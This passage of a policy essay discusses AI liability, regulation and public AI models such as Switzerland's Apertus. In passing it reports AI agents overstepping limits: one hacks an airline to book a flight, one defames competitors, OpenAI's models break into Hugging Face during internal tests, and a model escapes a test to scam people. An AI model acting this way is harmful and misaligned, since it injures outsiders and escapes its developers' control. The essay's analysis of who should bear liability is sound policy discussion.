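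Ottenheimer also doubts that lawsuits can deal with errors that are mostly trivial. Schneier and Sanders estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every search produces a summary. Few people would sue over a wrong restaurant review, but liability works better for serious errors. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google because a summary falsely called him a sex offender.

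Ottenheimer objects mainly to the essay's example of an AI agent from Visa and OpenAI that shops for its user. Schneier and Sanders ask whether Visa will take responsibility for a purchase the user does not want. But Air Canada's chatbot spoke to customers for the airline, whereas a shopping agent acts for the customer, who is arguably its deployer. Ottenheimer would make Visa pay if the agent malfunctions, and make customers pay for authorized purchases they merely regret. Otherwise, customers could blame the agent whenever they changed their minds. He adds that Visa could use its terms of service to escape liability anyway.

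His distinction works for disputes between Visa and its customers, but an agent can also harm strangers. In Schneier's example, an agent hacks an airline to book a sold-out flight. If only the deployer is liable, the airline must sue a customer who did not foresee the attack and could not have prevented it. Like the camera maker with $2 million, that customer probably cannot pay for the damage. The developer has more money and more control over the model, which is a reason to hold the developer liable as well.

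### Unlimited exposure for developers

Courts have only begun to work out when AI developers are liable for harm. Steep (2026) writes in *Unlimited Liability* that US law generally does not hold AI vendors automatically liable for wrong outputs, so a victim usually has to prove negligence, misrepresentation or a specific duty of care. But software companies are no longer as safe from lawsuits as they were. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* cites a case that parents brought against Snap after a fatal car crash, over a filter that displayed a user's speed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case go ahead, without deciding whether Snap was liable.

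Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, worries that developers will be held liable for everything their customers do. In his example, a startup builds a sales agent on another company's model and sells it to a struggling business. The managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it defames their competitors. The business, the startup and the developer could all be partly responsible, but the victims will sue the developer because it has the most money. The developer must admit in court that it cannot fully predict its model, and its published safety plan becomes evidence that it knew of the danger. A judge's ruling then sets policy for the whole industry, although no voter or elected official has approved it.

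Ball argues that the United States has limited such claims against railways, telephone networks, electricity companies and internet providers. If an AI developer had to pay for all the harm done with its model but collected only a small part of the benefit, it might withdraw a model that was worth keeping. He proposes that competing private bodies, overseen by the government, certify developers' safety practices. Developers would choose which body to use, and those that did not take part would still face ordinary liability. The bodies might compete by being lenient, so the scheme depends on how well the government supervises them.

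Ball and Schneier disagree less than they seem to. Under the deployer rule, the business that told its agent to be aggressive would pay for the defamation. Ball accepts that developers should pay for their own misconduct. Well before the attack on Hugging Face, he wrote that xAI should be liable if a model escaped from an internal test and began to scam people, a scenario he called "outlandish". OpenAI's break-in was close to that scenario. The hard cases are in between, where a model has a flaw that the developer could have fixed and a customer uses it carelessly.

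### Instead of regulation, or alongside it?

In September 2026, several writers on the American right presented liability as a reason not to regulate AI. City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) called the traditional tort system, under which people sue for injuries, "well equipped" for the job. Bolt (2026) also favoured existing tort law in *Here’s What a Conservative Approach to AI Regulation Could Look Like*, and Chisholm (2026) did the same the following month in *Before Regulating AI, Try the Laws We Already Have*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article from that January, makes the fullest case. It argues that statutes written for a new technology protect established companies and discourage experiments, while general legal principles adapt.

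The investor Joe Lonsdale endorsed liability and attacked regulation in an interview that David Sacks, another investor, promoted. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objected in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*. He wants companies to pay for the damage they cause, but points out that aviation has both liability and detailed safety rules. Karen Kornbluh, a former White House technology official, added that cars, drugs and financial services also have government standards, verification and investigations of incidents.

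Senator Josh Hawley had put the same question to Marcus in the Senate in 2023. Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Marcus answered that lawsuits can take a decade or more and that nobody knew how some existing laws applied to AI. Marcus writes that by 2026 Hawley supported both remedies.

Shavell's analysis mostly supports Marcus. Liability alone is enough only if companies expect to be sued for all the harm they do, can pay for it and understand the risk. An AI developer may meet the first two conditions when its model breaks into one company and the victim can trace the attack. It fails the first when the harm falls on thousands of people who cannot identify its source, and the second when the damage exceeds everything the developer owns. The case for regulation still depends on the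 regulator knowing what to demand, which is far from certain with AI.

It also requires officials whom people trust. The economist Baker (2026), in *On the Money*, thinks sensible regulation would be best but doubts that the Trump administration would provide it. He therefore proposes criminal liability for AI companies and their managers. Prison has an advantage over damages, since managers can be jailed even if the company cannot pay. But prosecutors are officials too, and Baker expects nothing from the current Justice Department, so the threat of prosecution would have to come from elsewhere.

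### What governments have done

The European Union has adopted both remedies for connected products. Its Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 sets minimum standards, including secure default settings and security updates. Manufacturers must report actively exploited flaws from September 2026, and most other requirements apply from December 2027. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by December 9, 2026, extends strict liability to software, including AI. It also lets courts presume that a product was defective, or caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this too difficult to prove. That raises q in the camera example. However, only individuals can claim, for losses such as injury or damaged property, so the directive would help a patient whose pacemaker failed but not the companies that lost sales when Dyn went down.

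US states have focused on making the largest AI developers disclose more. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) in the trade publication The Paypers. New York's law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. An Illinois law takes effect the same day. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers. The audits start in 2028 and might find some dangers the company has missed and so cannot disclose.

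Anthropic released its Fable model on June 9, 2026. Three days later, Schneier writes, the U.S. government classified it as a dangerous munition and barred foreign nationals from using it under export controls. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American, so it shut off access for everyone. The model became available again on July 1, according to the legal publication Lawfare.

Schneier had wanted regulation for years, but he thought the order would not help because the danger came from the general progress of AI, not from one model. Much of a model's power depends on its harness, the ordinary software that gives it tools and directs its work. A Prague company had used a better harness to reproduce Anthropic's few verifiable hacking results with a smaller, cheaper model. Another group had matched Fable's performance by combining several cheaper models. Because rival companies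 were only months behind, Schneier expected a ban to gain a little time at best. That time would be useful only if countries agreed on how to use it, and they had no means of reaching an agreement. He thought it better to fund public AI models and safer open-source harnesses.

His criticism also applies, in part, to the national agency he proposed in 2017. Such an agency could set the same rules for every company that sells AI in the United States, including foreign ones, instead of singling out Anthropic. But it could do little about a capable model that anyone can download and run. Schneier conceded in 2017 that a domestic regulator would struggle with an international problem.

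## Public AI as a competitor to company models

Schneier's other remedy is for governments to build AI themselves. He and Nathan Sanders want public AI, or an AI public option, meaning AI models that public institutions develop and run under democratic control. The term "public option" comes from American health policy, where it means a government insurance plan that people can choose instead of a private one. Companies would still sell their own models, which would compete with the public ones.

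### What counts as public AI

A company's free chatbot is not public AI, because the company still decides how to train it and whom it serves. A company model that the government licenses for public use does not qualify either. In *On the Need for an AI Public Option*, a 2023 essay for Foreign Policy, Schneier and Sanders object that under such a license the public could not see in detail how the company trained the model and would have no control over it.

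Anyone can download and adapt open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, but their makers need not disclose the training data, and they alone decide what to build next. Open-source models also come with the training code and information about the data, but private organizations can make those too. Schneier and Sanders welcome models from nonprofits but do not consider them a substitute for public AI, because donors and leaders can change course. They cite OpenAI, which started as a nonprofit.

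"Sovereign AI" is the idea that every country needs its own AI infrastructure. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) warn that big technology companies use the phrase to sell to governments, and that the public can end up paying without gaining control. But the phrase doesn't reliably indicate a corporate product, because the home page of the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus*, the public model they praise most, also advertises it as a model "for Sovereign AI".

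### How it would put pressure on companies

In their 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders put the computing cost of training one competitive language model at $100 million or more. Few start-ups could pay that without help from the big technology companies, but a government could. They proposed a federal programme, which they compared to the government's research on energy and medicine. The programme would not require the government to own chip factories or data centres.

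In *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), Schneier writes that a public model would set a baseline of price, quality and ethical practice that companies "would have to match or exceed to compete". In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), excerpted as *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders add that public developers have no shareholders to satisfy. They also argue that democratic governments should not use secret commercial models to make civic decisions, and that states and cities could build models as well.

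The argument has four steps:

1. A public institution builds a model and publishes its training data and the trade-offs it made.
2. People can use the model free or at cost.
3. A company that treats its users worse loses some of them.
4. To keep them, the company must treat them as well as the public model does, or offer something else that makes up for the difference.

The fourth step depends heavily on how good the public model is. In the traveller example, the company's AI assistant earns a $10 commission by recommending a hotel that is $30 worse for the traveller. Suppose a public assistant gives honest advice but is less capable in other ways, and the traveller would pay $100 a year for the extra capability. A traveller who takes four trips a year loses $120 to bad advice and should switch. But the company can prevent this by giving honest advice on one trip in four, which cuts the loss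 to $90. If the extra capability were worth only $20 a year, misleading the traveller even once a year would give them reason to switch.

The traveller also has to notice the problem, which is easier with two assistants because anyone can ask both about the same hotels and investigate any disagreement.

### Switzerland's Apertus

Researchers at ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in September 2025. Its two models have 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1,811 languages, with about 40% of the data in languages other than English, using up to 4,096 processors on Alps, a public supercomputer (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., *Apertus*, 2025).

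The training data came only from openly available sources. Website owners can use a robots.txt file to tell AI crawlers to stay away. The team followed the instructions in force in January 2025 and also applied them to copies of the same sites that others had collected earlier. To keep the models from reproducing their training text, the team used a method that skips some tokens when scoring the model's predictions. This largely prevented word-for-word recall, even of passages repeated 128 times in training.

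The team published the weights, the code, intermediate versions and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can check every stage. The team therefore satisfies the first step of the argument better than any leading company does. Democratic control is less direct than the definition suggests, since university researchers, not elected officials, made these choices.

The Apertus models are much weaker than the best commercial ones. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses and likes Apertus, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the leading US models when it came out (quoted in Ibrahim, 2026, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). In the Apertus team's own tests, the original 70-billion-parameter model scored well below open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning.

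Apertus 1.5 followed in July 2026. Public AI offers the model through a free public chat service. Its post *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) lists image understanding, an optional reasoning mode and room for four times as much text. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, found version 1.5 better than the first version but still behind commercial models, especially at keeping every part of an answer faithful to its sources. Liip had not used Apertus in any client project.

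By September 2026 people had downloaded Apertus more than four million times. Downloads are a poor measure of use, but Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads its user community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments. The canton of Ticino uses it to translate sensitive government documents, and Artificialy often prefers it to other models for such work. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Basel news outlet uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have contradicted themselves. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reported that Proton, which makes the AI assistant Lumo, agreed in September to pass on feedback that its users volunteer.

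Schneier and Sanders concede that Apertus "doesn't seriously compete" with the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models on performance, but say it is far ahead in transparency, sustainability and compliance with EU rules. They call it "suggestive" of how public institutions could put pressure on companies, but name no company that has changed its behaviour because of it. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". It can still compete in narrower markets such as translation, but so far it poses little threat to companies that sell general assistants.

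Part of the gap may be permanent. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, another public programme, told Ibrahim that a truly open-source project has to do without some data and performs worse as a result. Openness makes Apertus easy to trust, but the weaker performance that comes with it is a reason to choose another model.

AI Singapore chose Apertus anyway, because it wanted to know exactly what the training data were. Its SEA-LION project adapted Apertus and other models to Southeast Asian languages. Schneier and Sanders single out Singapore and Switzerland for investing heavily in public models. Elsewhere, public money has often gone partly to private firms. In their 2023 essay, Schneier and Sanders described a European Union programme that spent €1 billion a year on public laboratories, universities and companies, and a Chinese one that relied on favoured companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

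### Owning half of the companies

US Senator Bernie Sanders has a different plan for giving the public control of AI. *The time has come to reclaim what was stolen from us* (Hale, 2026) reported in June that he wanted Americans to own half of the big AI companies through a sovereign wealth (state-owned investment) fund. According to an AP News report quoted in *Bernie Sanders unveils $7T plan to give Americans control of AI industry*, his bill would pay for the fund with a one-time 50% tax on the companies' stock. The bill would cover any AI company with $200 million in annual AI sales. The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions, and the public would share in the profits.

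Schneier and Nathan Sanders support both aims but think that owning the companies would tie the government to their profits. If the fund holds shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, its managers will want Nvidia to sell more chips, just as private investors do. Norway's wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and Schneier and Nathan Sanders say this has made the Norwegian government less willing to act on climate change without making the companies greener. They also suspect that AI billionaires are open to the senator's idea because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they would give up.

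Suppose a safety rule would save the public $10 billion and reduce a company's value by $6 billion. A government that owned half the company would lose $3 billion on its shares, but the public would still gain $7 billion overall, so the government should adopt the rule. Fund managers whose job is to earn returns would consider only the $3 billion loss. The risk that the government rejects such a rule is greatest if those managers, or politicians who want to spend the fund's income, have a say in regulation.

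Schneier and Nathan Sanders would separate the two aims, using taxes to share the wealth and a public model to influence how companies behave. Several tax proposals were already circulating. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) reported that Senator Elizabeth Warren wants an excise tax on the energy that data centres use, and that others want to tax tokens. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a token tax that would pay for housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs*, Polcz and Bearer-Friend (2026) call a tax the best way to secure the public's position as "a co-owner of AI".

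Taxes do not entirely avoid the conflict of interest, because a government that depends on a token tax would also lose money when people use less AI. But it would have no shares to protect, and it could tax every company at the same rate without caring which one succeeded.

Two months after rejecting the senator's plan, the two authors wrote that the United States should nationalize OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them. This can be reconciled with their objection, because a government that owned a whole company could run it as a public institution instead of an investment.

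### The November 2026 plan

After Democrats won the midterm elections, *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) urged the party to agree on an AI policy before the 2028 presidential campaign. Voters seemed ready for one, since an October survey had found that 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation. The plan is to limit the power of big technology companies, develop AI that benefits everybody, and let people decide where it is used.

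The first part starts with data centres, whose developers would have to match their power consumption with new clean energy and install storage to relieve the grid. Congress would require states that receive federal energy and economic grants to make their cities sign binding agreements with developers that include a minimum annual payment for each megawatt-hour used. Schneier and Sanders want to protect towns from companies with far more money, and cite a British developer that secured more than £200 million in public guarantees and then backtracked on a promise to use renewable energy. They also borrow from Warren on taxing AI companies.

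### Which market failures would it correct?

A public model does most to reduce market power, because it gives customers an alternative that no company can buy or withdraw. Free Chinese models already provide some of this competition, and many of them perform better than Apertus. A public model has the further advantage that its owner has no commercial reason to exploit users. This matters most for tasks in which users cannot detect a conflict of interest.

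Public AI helps less with hidden quality. Outsiders can inspect Apertus, and in August 2026 AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026) graded the developers' published summary of its training data. The summary scored 100 out of 100 for completeness, but its general information section scored only 48 for clarity. But knowing a model's training data does not reveal how it will behave, and Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that Apertus may still invent facts and produce toxic text. Customers also learn nothing about a company's model from Apertus's openness unless they come to expect the same disclosure from everyone.

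A better public alternative would not have protected outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not OpenAI's customer when OpenAI's models broke into it. The senator's plan might do more for outsiders, since government directors could demand stricter controls on internal tests. An energy tax would make companies pay for some of the burden that data centres impose, but it would not make their agents safer. At $10 per megawatt-hour, two developers that each use 1 million megawatt-hours would both owe $10 million, even if only one of them had spent anything on containing its agents. Schneier and Sanders accept that public AI has to accompany regulation.

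A public model can also harm outsiders. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models such as Apertus could help defend against cyberattacks, but that criminals can exploit the same abilities. Improving a downloadable public model puts more pressure on companies but also makes the model more useful to attackers. One reader of Schneier's 2024 essay thought advanced AI was so dangerous that the public option should be the only one, with no public release of its code. That would avoid a race between companies, but it would also end the competition that Schneier wants.

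### Cost, competence and trust

To keep up with the leading companies, a government would have to keep paying for new training runs. Schneier and Sanders reply that wider access would be worth having even if public AI were worse and improved more slowly. The effect on competition is a better defence of the cost. Suppose a public model costs $100 million a year and nobody uses it, but its existence leads companies to improve their service to 40 million customers by an amount worth $5 a year to each. The customers' total gain of $200 million exceeds the model's cost. If the model is too weak for companies to see it as a threat, the money is wasted.

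Another reader objected in 2023 that Congress gets its AI expertise from the private sector and would hire the same companies. Apertus shows that a government can build at least a modest model without them, but Switzerland already had the supercomputer and the researchers. A third reader asked what would stop the owners of commercial data centres from spying on a public model or manipulating it. Schneier and Sanders had said that governments need not own the data centres, but this risk is a good reason to use public ones for sensitive work.

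A government could also use the same model to watch its citizens or shape their opinions. Schneier and Sanders admit that the US government is not a perfectly secure or responsible keeper of people's data, and that a country could build public AI for the "oppression of its own citizens". They answer that voters have more say over a democratic government than customers have over a company, especially one with little competition. But having a vote gives little protection to an unpopular minority, which can lose every election.

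Openness protects such people better because they can run the model on their own machines, where the government cannot read their conversations. The Basel journalists already do this, and the Apertus team has released 16 smaller models for computers with limited power. Openness also helps with national bias. Schneier and Sanders expect that Americans and Chinese people will not trust public AI from each other's countries. But foreigners can inspect an open model and retrain it to suit their own needs, as AI Singapore did with Apertus.
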